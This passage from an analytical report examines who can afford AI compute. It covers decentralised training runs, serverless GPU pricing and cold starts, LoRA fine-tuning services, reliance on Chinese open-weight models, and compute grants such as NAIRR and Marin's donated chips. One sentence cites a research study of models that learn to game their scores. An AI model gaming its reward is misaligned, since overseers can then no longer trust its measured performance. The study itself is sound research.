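The 2026 runs fell behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out a little over a year earlier, whereas the trend would have produced an increase of around 50-fold. Covenant-72B was still within the range Epoch AI had given for 2025 runs. Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. Meanwhile, the largest centralised run rose to an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with GPT-6 Astra, about 2,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap has therefore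 widened, although two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. A run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP that takes 80 days averages about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To match GPT-6 Astra's compute in 100 days, the network would need about 1,600 times that average speed, which would take roughly 27,000 contributors with eight B200s each. This estimate does not account for any loss of quality from adding so many sites.

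It is unclear whether so many people would take part. Pluralis received more than three million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, and most were repeats sent automatically by software while the run was full. Pluralis admitted 208 of those addresses. A better reward or a more exciting model might attract many more people, and the run's cap of 60 machines gave people little reason to keep trying.

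Coordination also gets harder. When contributors joined the Pluralis run, the shared directory that machines used to find one another became nine to ten times slower at first. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to the busiest part of the model, because more copies of that part would have drifted further apart, and the slower learning would have outweighed the extra speed. Wider models ease the demands on bandwidth but don't reduce this drift.

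### Who gains most

Large companies also have reason to train across several sites, because power and cooling limit how large a cluster a single data centre can hold. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google and the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join sites in different regions. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, with another about 50 miles away, and says Google is connecting sites in the area with fast fibre.

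A private fibre link removes most of the difficulty. The full 32-bit update for a model of 72 billion parameters takes almost 11 hours to send at 60 megabits a second, but 2.3 seconds at one terabit a second. A company with such links can synchronise often and avoid heavy compression. If it also uses DiLoCo, it loses much less from copies of the model drifting apart, because it has a handful of sites instead of thousands. Because it owns all the machines, it does not have to check for cheating or discard a third of the work.

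The methods are also useful inside a data centre, because they can keep training going when a machine fails. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora*. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done significant research on such methods, partly to tolerate faults and reuse older chips.

These companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, because they can afford something better. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta's Muse models rely on Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale cluster. A developer that wanted ten gigawatts for one run could link ten such sites. This would raise the limit on the size of training runs, and smaller groups would fall further behind even as their methods improved.

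Smaller cloud companies can use the same approach. WhiteFibre now sells two data centres, 83 kilometres apart and connected by 12 strands of leased fibre, as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). A customer gets more chips than either building could offer, but still rents them from one provider, which knows who the customer is.

Among groups without their own data centres, those with a few good servers each have the most to gain. Several universities with eight-GPU machines and fast connections could together train a model the size of Covenant-72B without moving the machines or renting a cluster. Owners of single consumer GPUs can contribute to a split model or generate answers for reinforcement learning, but they depend more on whoever coordinates the work. If these projects publish their models, many more people will benefit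 from downloading them than from helping to train them.

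## What serverless platforms offer developers who own no hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it requires a chip with enough memory to hold it, and training it further requires more memory. A serverless platform supplies the chips for as long as the work lasts.

Some serverless platforms keep popular models running for all their customers and charge by the token. Others run a model and software that the customer supplies, and charge by the second for the GPU.

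### From request to answer

When someone sends a request to a customer's own model, the platform looks for a worker, a running copy of the software with the model already in GPU memory. If one is free, the answer can start at once. Otherwise the platform takes a GPU from its shared pool and starts a new worker while the user waits, which engineers call a cold start. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a cold start of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on a server that had never run it, in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*. The time for the last step below is their total minus the times for the other steps.

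| Step | What the server does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Start the process | Loads general software libraries | 7.5 |
| Start the engine | Starts a second process, prepares the GPU and reads the model's design | 17.2 |
| Load the weights | Copies the parameters from disk to GPU memory | 6.9 |
| Compile | Turns the model into code tuned for the GPU | 24.4 |
| Measure memory | Does a trial run to see how much memory is left for users' conversations | 12.6 |
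| Record commands | Saves the GPU's commands for producing a token, so that it can replay them quickly | 5.7 |
| Total | | 74.3 |

Cold starts took 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and loading the weights accounted for only 5% to 11% of that. Many of the other steps give the same result on every server. Kim and colleagues therefore had the first server store its results in memory that other servers could read, and did the general setup in advance. Cold starts fell to 11 to 21 seconds, though only in a test with two servers and emulated shared memory.

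Start-up times vary with the software and the state of the server. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) measured about 20 seconds for a model with three billion parameters, using an older version of the same program, vLLM, with the model's files already in ordinary memory. Times differed more than fourfold across nine releases of vLLM. The server's ordinary processor did most of the start-up work, and Google Cloud warns that many customers run short of processor power at this stage without realising it.

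Loading time matters more for very large models. Qwen2.5-7B takes up about 15 gigabytes, so the server loaded roughly 2.2 gigabytes a second. Inkling, an open-weight model that the American start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters (Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026)). At 4 bits a parameter, it takes up about 490 gigabytes and would need almost four minutes to load at that speed. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a system called FlashServe that started models up to 49 times faster than fetching them from Amazon's remote storage and reduced the cost of idle GPUs by 32%.

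Providers advertise much shorter delays. Runpod's *Dedicated Serverless GPU API endpoints* promises cold starts of under 200 milliseconds, but the company achieves short delays partly by keeping GPUs warm beforehand. Modal's *Cold start performance* says that containers, the packages that hold a customer's software, boot in about one second but cannot take requests until the customer's own start-up code has run, which can take minutes.

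A platform can also save a snapshot of a worker that has already started and restore it later. NVIDIA's *Snapshot* reports that restoring takes about ten seconds, compared with a minute for a cold start, and an NVIDIA prototype starts a 120-billion-parameter model in under five seconds. Modal warns that its snapshots do not speed up loading weights from storage, so they may not help when loading causes most of the delay.

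After the last request, the worker waits in case another arrives, by default for five seconds on Runpod and up to 60 seconds on Modal. If none does, the platform shuts the worker down and returns the GPU to the pool. Engineers call this scaling to zero, and it means a model with no users doesn't occupy any GPUs.

A model usually has a GPU's memory to itself while its worker is running. *Tangram* (2025) proposes letting several models share that memory, because platforms often reload the same models.

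### Why platforms batch requests

A chip that served one user at a time would waste most of its computing speed, because it has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. For a model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each, an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

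The server therefore batches requests, producing one token for each of many users every time it reads the parameters. It can produce about 200 tokens a second for a single user, or nearly 10,000 a second in total for 50 users, at almost the same cost. Batching reaches its limit when the users' conversations fill the memory or the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters.

On a popular model, a platform can put different customers' requests in the same batch and charge each customer by the token. A customer with a model that nobody else uses has only its own users' requests to fill the batch, and it pays for the whole chip.

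### When a rented chip is cheaper

Runpod rents out the same types of chip both ways. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed an H100 at $4.39 an hour for ordinary rental and $5.89 for serverless use in early December 2026. The rent is the same whether or not the chip is busy, so the break-even point is the ratio of the two prices:

4.39 / 5.89 ≈ 75%

Renting the chip for a 730-hour month costs $3,205, which would buy 544 serverless hours, or about 18 hours a day. Renting is cheaper if the chip is busy for longer than that. The ratio of rental price to serverless price is similar for the other data-centre chips in the table and lower for the RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. It varies widely among Runpod's cheaper data-centre chips. For example, it is 48% for the A40 and 92% for the L4.

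| Chip | Rented, per hour | Serverless, per hour | Renting is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $0.89 | $1.34 | 66% |
| A100 SXM | $2.19 | $2.99 | 73% |
| H100 SXM | $4.39 | $5.89 | 75% |
| H200 | $5.29 | $6.99 | 76% |
| B200 | $8.99 | $12.19 | 74% |

Comparing providers is harder. Modal charges $0.001192 a second for an H100, or $4.29 an hour, which is less than Runpod's rent. Processor cores and ordinary memory cost extra, and eight cores with 64 gigabytes bring the total to about $5.18 an hour. At that price, renting from Runpod is cheaper only if the chip is busy more than 85% of the time. But Modal may interrupt jobs at this price, and it charges three times as much for jobs it will not interrupt. Compared with the higher price, renting from Runpod is cheaper if the chip is busy more than 28% of the time.

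Prices also change quickly. Runpod's serverless H100 cost $4.79 an hour in October, so the price rose by 23% in about two months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had already reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in April 2026, and listed demand for open models such as GLM and Kimi as one cause.

The busy share has to include all the time the customer pays for, which Runpod's *Pricing* lists as start-up, the work itself and the idle wait afterwards. Suppose an app gets one request every ten minutes and takes five seconds to answer it. With a 74-second cold start and a five-second idle wait, the customer pays for 84 seconds per request. That adds up to 3.4 hours a day, or about $20, compared with $105 to rent the chip for the day. Only 12 minutes of the paid time go into answering, and every user waits over a minute. With a ten-second start from a snapshot, the daily bill would be under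 $5.

If a request arrives every 30 seconds and the worker shuts down only after 60 idle seconds, the worker never stops. Users no longer wait for a cold start, but the customer pays $141 a day for a chip it could rent for $105.

Few services have steady enough demand to keep all their chips busy. Kabakibo and colleagues examined records from several large services and found that peak demand was 2 to 20 times the average. A company that rented enough chips for such a peak would use 5% to 50% of them on average.

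Renting chips for constant demand and using serverless chips for the rest can be cheaper than doing either alone. For example, a service might need ten H100s for two hours a day and two for the other 22. Renting ten all day costs $1,054, and using only serverless chips costs $377. Renting two all day and using eight serverless chips for the two busy hours costs $305.

For a large popular model, the relevant comparison is between the hourly price of a dedicated machine and the price per token. Doubleword's *Inkling* priced one such model's output at $4.00 per million tokens in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers the same model on eight dedicated H200s for $40 an hour. Counting output alone, a customer would have to generate ten million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 a second, before the dedicated machine was cheaper. At 50 tokens a second per user, that means 56 people using it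 at once, day and night, which a small team will rarely have.

### Borrowing chips from volunteers

Developers can also use volunteer networks to run models too large for their own machines. BigScience's *Petals* splits the model's layers across participants' machines, as the Pluralis-8B run did, but running a model this way takes much less communication than training it. For Llama 2 70B, one token's intermediate result is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which takes 2 milliseconds to send at 60 megabits a second.

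The delay between machines is the bigger problem, because the model must finish one token before it starts the next. If each token crosses five connections with a delay of 30 milliseconds each, it spends 150 milliseconds in transit, so the user gets fewer than seven tokens a second however fast the GPUs are. Petals reports top speeds of 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B and 4 for Falcon 180B. That is fast enough for a chat, but a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take about 28 minutes at the higher speed.

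Mesh LLM, a newer project, splits a model across machines only when the model is too big for one, according to McKelvey (2026) in *Mesh LLM*. Otherwise, it runs the model on the user's own machine or sends the request to another machine that has already loaded it. Its catalogue includes models with up to 235 billion parameters. McKelvey, whose company makes the networking software behind Mesh LLM, gives no speeds.

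Participants can form a private group or join a public one. In a public group, strangers' machines process the user's text, so a private group is safer for confidential work. A company with idle GPUs in one office also gets much shorter delays than volunteers in different countries. Either way, the service depends on enough people leaving their machines on.

### Small adapters on a shared model

Fine-tuning could undo the savings from batching. If 100 customers each change all of a model's parameters, the platform must store and run 100 different models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, called an adapter.

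A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the modified version of one matrix as

W′ = W + γBA

Here W is the original matrix, B and A are the two small matrices that make up the adapter, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. A higher rank lets the adapter learn more but makes it larger.

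Training an adapter takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, which has to store the direction of change for each parameter and a record of recent changes, often at high precision. Full fine-tuning commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with eight billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. With LoRA, the unchanged parameters take 16 gigabytes and an adapter with 1% as many parameters adds just over one, not counting the memory used to process the text. The amount of computation falls much less, because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

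Adapters also reduce the storage needed to serve many custom models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the storage for N versions as one base model plus N adapters. For 100 versions of the eight-billion-parameter model, that is 16 gigabytes for the base model plus 0.16 gigabytes for each adapter, or 32 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 gigabytes for 100 full copies.

The server can answer requests for different versions in one batch. *ExpertWeave* (2025) explains that the server first does the calculation with the shared matrix for all the requests, then adds the result from each customer's own adapter. This takes some extra computation and time. Even small adapters can together take up a lot of memory. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example with 500 adapters of two gigabytes each, a terabyte in total, which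 servers keep in ordinary memory and fetch when needed.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even with a rank of 1. The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this result, but its explanation is plausible. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. If each score provides one bit of information, the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn, which could fit in even the smallest adapter, with three million parameters. LoRA did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter, which makes it a poor substitute for pre-training.

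### Training on someone else's machines

Thinking Machines sells this kind of training through a service called Tinker. Before it existed, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026), post-training a model meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs and fixing failed runs. With Tinker, customers write an ordinary Python program that runs on their own computer and sends instructions to the company's GPUs. In reinforcement learning, the program repeats four steps:

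1. It sends a set of problems, and Tinker has the model write several answers to each.
2. The customer's code scores the answers.
3. The program returns the scored answers, and Tinker does the forward and backward passes to find how the adapter should change.
4. Tinker updates the adapter, and the next round uses the new version.

The customer chooses the data, the scoring and the training method, and VentureBeat reports that LoRA lets several customers' jobs share the same pool of chips. Sharing matters most for very large models. Since December 2025, customers have been able to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (Thinking Machines' *Tinker*). Its weights would need seven H100 chips even at 4 bits a parameter. Thinking Machines also handles every step of the training, unlike a company that only rents out chips.

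Tinker charges separately for reading text, generating it and training on it. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), training Qwen3-8B has cost $0.44 per million tokens since July, so training on ten million tokens costs $4.40. Huynh, who works for a competing cloud company, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs for small models. That estimate seems fair, because a million tokens take about 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule, which would cost 15 cents on Runpod's rented H100 at 40% utilisation. A developer with a short job may still save money with Tinker, because setting up the rented machine also takes time.

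Research groups already rely on Tinker. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a study of models that learn to game their scores, used no GPUs of its own. Its 24 reinforcement learning runs took one to ten hours each. The project spent about $4,000 on Tinker, including the cost of running the model, and more than $1,000 on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

An AI model can now do much of the customer's work. In November 2026, Thinking Machines presented Inkling 2 Small and had it fine-tune another model, Qwen3.5-4B. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. The fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than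 the original's. This means that it learned the patterns in the data, but a buyer would also want to know how much better it did the task.

### The base model still comes from someone else

For a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, a small team can adapt a strong model and serve it to users. Creating that model is far more expensive. Thinking Machines trained the first Inkling on 45 trillion tokens with 41 billion active parameters, which comes to

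6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, this run would take 7.7 million H100-hours and cost about $15 million at $2 an hour, about 36,000 times as much as the Qwen3.5-4B job. Runpod's customers can start clusters of up to 64 GPUs without a special contract. With 64 H100s, the run would take almost 14 years.

Many more teams can therefore adapt a model through fine-tuning than can create one. With a modest dataset, a team can teach a model the format of its contracts or the style of its code. A small adapter is unlikely to make up for weak reasoning or poor coverage of a language in the base model. The team also inherits the base model's flaws, usually without being able to see the data it was trained on.

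A team keeps any weights it has downloaded, but it may lose the service that runs them. Doubleword stopped offering Inkling on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the model's release, and recommended a model from Nvidia instead. An adapter trained for Inkling will not work with a model of a different design, so a customer who switched would have to train a new one. Because Inkling's weights are open, the customer could run it elsewhere instead, but the dedicated machine from Hugging Face would cost about $29,000 a month.

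### Why so many of the base models are Chinese

Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* introduced a service much like Tinker and named three model families, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, all from China. Inkling 2 Small ranked first among open-weight models from outside China, with a score of 31 on a general index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

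American companies use the Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and good enough. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is switching to them to reduce costs. The San Francisco company Harvey built its first in-house model, for legal work, by post-training Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Even Thinking Machines, which pre-trained Inkling itself, used data generated by an earlier Kimi model in the final phase of training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

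In July 2026, 179 American start-ups signed a letter against a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models. The signatories, who had an interest in a high number, claim that nearly half of the start-up products surveyed depend directly on such models, according to *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that 80% of the open-source AI start-ups pitching to Andreessen Horowitz build on Chinese models, but this figure excludes start-ups that use closed models. The exact share is uncertain, but a ban would disrupt many small companies. They could lose the right to use model files they already have, and American platforms would probably have to stop hosting the models.

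The supply also depends on the developers' plans. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after presenting K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot might have less reason to publish its next model if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

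American officials have accused Moonshot of covertly using the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable to build K3. China rejects such accusations as groundless. If the accusations are true and American developers find a way to prevent such copying, the next Chinese open-weight models may be weaker or arrive later, which would affect the small teams that fine-tune them.

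## What compute credits and grants buy, and who receives them

Few universities or young companies can afford to pre-train a base model. Cloud companies, chip makers, foundations and governments give them compute, usually by dividing a large amount among many recipients. Each share is enough to fine-tune a model or train a small one. Gifts large enough for a large pre-training run are rare, but in 2026 one allowed a laboratory with ten full-time staff to train a 535-billion-parameter model.

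### Credits for chips and credits for models

Some credits pay for time on chips, which the holder can use for any kind of training. Others pay only for the output of a finished model, such as Anthropic's Claude. A researcher with the second kind can test the model or have it write code and label data, but cannot use the credits to pre-train a model.

NAIRR, the US programme for AI researchers, offers both. The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profit organisations. During the pilot, Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and Nvidia promised $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud. The cloud company Voltage Park gave one million hours on H100s. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access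 to Claude.

The dollar value of a donation is a poor measure of how much training it paid for. Microsoft's offer includes access to OpenAI's models through Azure as well as chips. Hugging Face's 100 grants are for demonstrations, evaluation, inference and fine-tuning. Another partner, Vocareum, gave $2.4 million in notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students, or $120 each. Each student's share is useful for coursework but would pay for only about 50 hours on an H100.

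### Who chooses, and on what terms

Cloud companies choose which start-ups get their credits, and the larger standard offers are worth about $200,000. A start-up can spend the credits only with the provider that issued them, at its prices and before a deadline.

The deadline matters because pre-training needs many chips at once. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, $200,000 buys about 85,000 hours on an H100. A start-up could use about ten chips for a year or 1,000 chips for three and a half days. The second plan suits a training run much better, but the provider must have 1,000 chips free at once, and credits don't reserve any. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had sold out completely.

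Public programmes take applications and usually award a set number of GPU-hours. When the European Union's EuroHPC opened its AI Factories to companies in 2025, it offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours to beginners and up to 50,000 through a faster route for experienced users. Companies that needed more had to apply for large-scale access. India subsidises GPU rental instead of giving compute away. It initially covered up to 40% of the price. At the full 40%, a GPU-hour priced at $2.35 would cost $1.41, and a fixed budget would buy two thirds more hours.

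Recipients of public compute also have to use whatever chips the machine contains. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, while LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, uses AMD chips. Software tuned for one may need weeks of work before it runs well on the other, which uses up part of a grant that may last only a few months.

### What the programmes buy

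The table converts each award into training compute at $2.35 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. For the start-up credit, the sum is

$200,000 ÷ $2.35 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The NAIRR rows assume that 600 research teams shared each donation equally. Actual awards differ, so the averages show only the rough scale. The public programmes' hours are counted as H100-hours, which overstates the computing power where the chips are older.

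| Programme | Size | Recipients | Total compute (FLOP) | Compute per recipient (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud start-up credit, larger standard offer | $200,000 | One start-up | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Google's support for European researchers, October 2026 | $3 million | Up to 200 researchers | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²¹ |
| Microsoft's credits for NAIRR | $20 million | About 600 teams | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²² |
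| Nvidia's cloud time for NAIRR | $24 million | About 600 teams | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Voltage Park's hours for NAIRR | 1 million H100-hours | About 600 teams | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| EuroHPC's faster route, 2025 rules | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | One company | 7.2 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²² |
| India's automatic approval | Just under 5,000 GPU-hours a month | One applicant | 7.2 × 10²¹ a month | 7.2 × 10²¹ a month |

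On these assumptions, the Microsoft and Nvidia donations together amount to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the outside estimate for GPT-4. Divided among 600 teams, that is 4.5 × 10²² FLOP per team, less than Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-1. The real figures are probably lower, because large clouds tend to charge more than $2.35 and some of the Microsoft money may have paid for model output.

Spreading the compute this widely is a reasonable choice for a science agency, because 600 teams can test 600 ideas, while a single large run can fail. But it means that the average recipient can't train a large language model, even though the programme as a whole has enough compute to do so. Only one donation from NAIRR's partners was aimed at a single model. It gave 100,000 GPU-hours to a research effort to train a foundation model for science. On H100s, that would be 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more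 than the start-up credit.

If 200 researchers split Google's $3 million evenly, each gets $15,000. If a researcher spends all of that on chip time, it buys about 6,400 H100-hours, enough for EngGPT2's post-training or about a third of the Pluralis-8B run.

Public machines can support much larger runs if their operators let one project use most of the chips. Isambard-AI could supply about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day at 40% utilisation, one and a half times what a $200,000 credit buys. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a similar case in Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Nothing else in the table provides a single recipient with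 close to that much compute.

### Academic researchers' access to chips

In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions about their computing power. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower, and only one in ten had access to H100s. The survey was small, and people who are short of chips may have been more likely to answer it. It also predates most of the public capacity that Europe and Britain have since built.

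The same researchers then measured what academics could train with the chips they had. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. One of Google's $15,000 shares would pay for more than three such runs. Academics can therefore pre-train small models for experiments on modest grants, though these are hundreds of times smaller than the leading open models.

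### Rising rents and fixed credits

A credit in dollars buys less computing time when GPU rental prices rise. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The monthly ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the middle of the market at about $2.40 in April. That was still below the roughly $3.05 customers paid in the first half of 2023, when H100s were new.

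Later figures come from other measures, so they do not form a single series with the contract prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of specialised AI clouds were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. By 28 November, the implied rental price was $2.95, up 2.1% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

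| Measure of the H100's price | Date | Price per hour | Hours for $200,000 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | 118,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | 85,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Transactions | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | 73,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Median advertised price | Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | 57,000 | 8.2 × 10²² |
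| Implied rental price | 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | 68,000 | 9.8 × 10²² |
| Runpod's listed price | Early December 2026 | $4.39 | 46,000 | 6.6 × 10²² |

Contract prices rose over those five months, so $200,000 bought 28% less compute. A start-up that planned a run in October 2025 and began it in March would have had to train on 28% fewer tokens or find another $76,000.

Most credit holders cannot get the contract price. Much of the rental market uses contracts of at least six months, often with 25% paid in advance. Start-ups with credits usually rent by the hour, and SemiAnalysis lists hourly H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026. AI laboratories made the shortage worse by renewing their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. On Amazon's cloud, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200, even on terms that let Amazon take the chip back. A B200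 is somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100. At $14 an hour, $200,000 buys about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 40% of the figure in the first table.

The type of chip also affects how much training a credit buys. In late November, an H200 cost $6.88 an hour and a B200 cost $9.52. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the same amount of arithmetic cost more than twice as much on an H200. The B200 is faster, but it still cost over $4 to do the work an H100 does in an hour. A team whose model fits on H100s would have got the most training from its credit by using them, if they were available.

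A grant in GPU-hours protects the recipient from changes in GPU prices. Voltage Park's million hours were worth $1.7 million at October 2025 prices and $2.35 million five months later, but researchers could do the same amount of training with them throughout. The donor gives up more revenue when prices rise, which may explain why companies usually prefer to give credits in dollars.

Rental prices may not keep rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 5.7% in the last week of November, while the H100's rose. If prices for older chips also start to fall, credits will buy more computing time later, provided they don't expire first.

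### Marin's years on Google's chips

The best documented case of large gifts is Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. It develops language models and publishes the weights, data recipe, code, failed experiments and live training logs. Open Athena, a non-profit that wants universities to have the abilities of leading AI laboratories, now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

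Google supplied the chips for Marin's early models through its TPU Research Cloud, which lends TPUs to researchers. It provided 512 TPU v5e cores for the project's first goal, matching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. The team trained that model, Marin 8B, on 12.75 trillion tokens. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), it equalled or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. The team wrote in its retrospective on the run that it did not plan the training phases in advance, and made decisions as timelines and the available data changed.

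Training Marin 8B took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than any run on pooled internet hardware in the earlier comparison. At $2.35 an hour, renting that much compute would cost about $1 million, the value of five start-up credits.

The team started training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, on free spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Training became unstable, with several jumps in the model's error, so the team changed the design mid-run and moved to a steadier block of older chips to finish. Most days one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hall concluded that one full-time engineer was not enough for a large run on borrowed infrastructure, and Marin joined Open Athena partly to hire more engineers.

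Snowball, which Marin released in October 2026, is a good guide to what a $200,000 credit could achieve. It has 67 billion parameters, uses about two billion of them for each token, and was trained on ten trillion tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what the credit buys at $2.35 per GPU-hour. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) rates the finished model as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of its size. In Marin's tests, the difference between Snowball and GPT-OSS was not statistically significant.

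A start-up with $200,000 would still struggle to reproduce Snowball from scratch. It would have to reach 40% utilisation, which is hard with a design that uses so few parameters at a time. It would also need money for experiments. Marin made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the one it released descends from a chain of 14. A start-up today can skip much of that work because Marin has published its code, data and mistakes.

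Better training methods could let a credit buy much more. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million on GB200 chips. A run ten times larger, for about $4 million, beat every open base model available at the time on tests of text prediction. These figures cover only the final runs, and Magic does not give the cost of the long period of research that preceded them. A team that already knew the methods could do a great deal with two or three start-up credits, but developing those methods would require much more.

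### A gift of 768 chips

In July 2026, Marin got access to 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, paid for them, and the cloud company CoreWeave hosted them. They were for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

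This is almost exactly as much compute as the example run in the first section uses. It is about 20 times what a $200,000 credit buys, five times what was used to train Covenant-72B, and less than a quarter of what Thinking Machines used for the first Inkling.

The value of the gift depends on the chip price used. The 768 chips provide about 2.1 million chip-hours from 15 July, when they became available, to the end of pre-training in early November. That compute would be worth about $8 million at $3.68 an hour, the price of the very similar B200 in SemiAnalysis' index, and about $20 million at the late November price of $9.52.

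Marin also had to move all its software from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs, which took a little over a month while it prepared the run. Years of free Google chips did not prevent this laboratory from changing supplier, but it had ten engineers and another donor ready, which few recipients of credits have.

### Fitting a model to a gift

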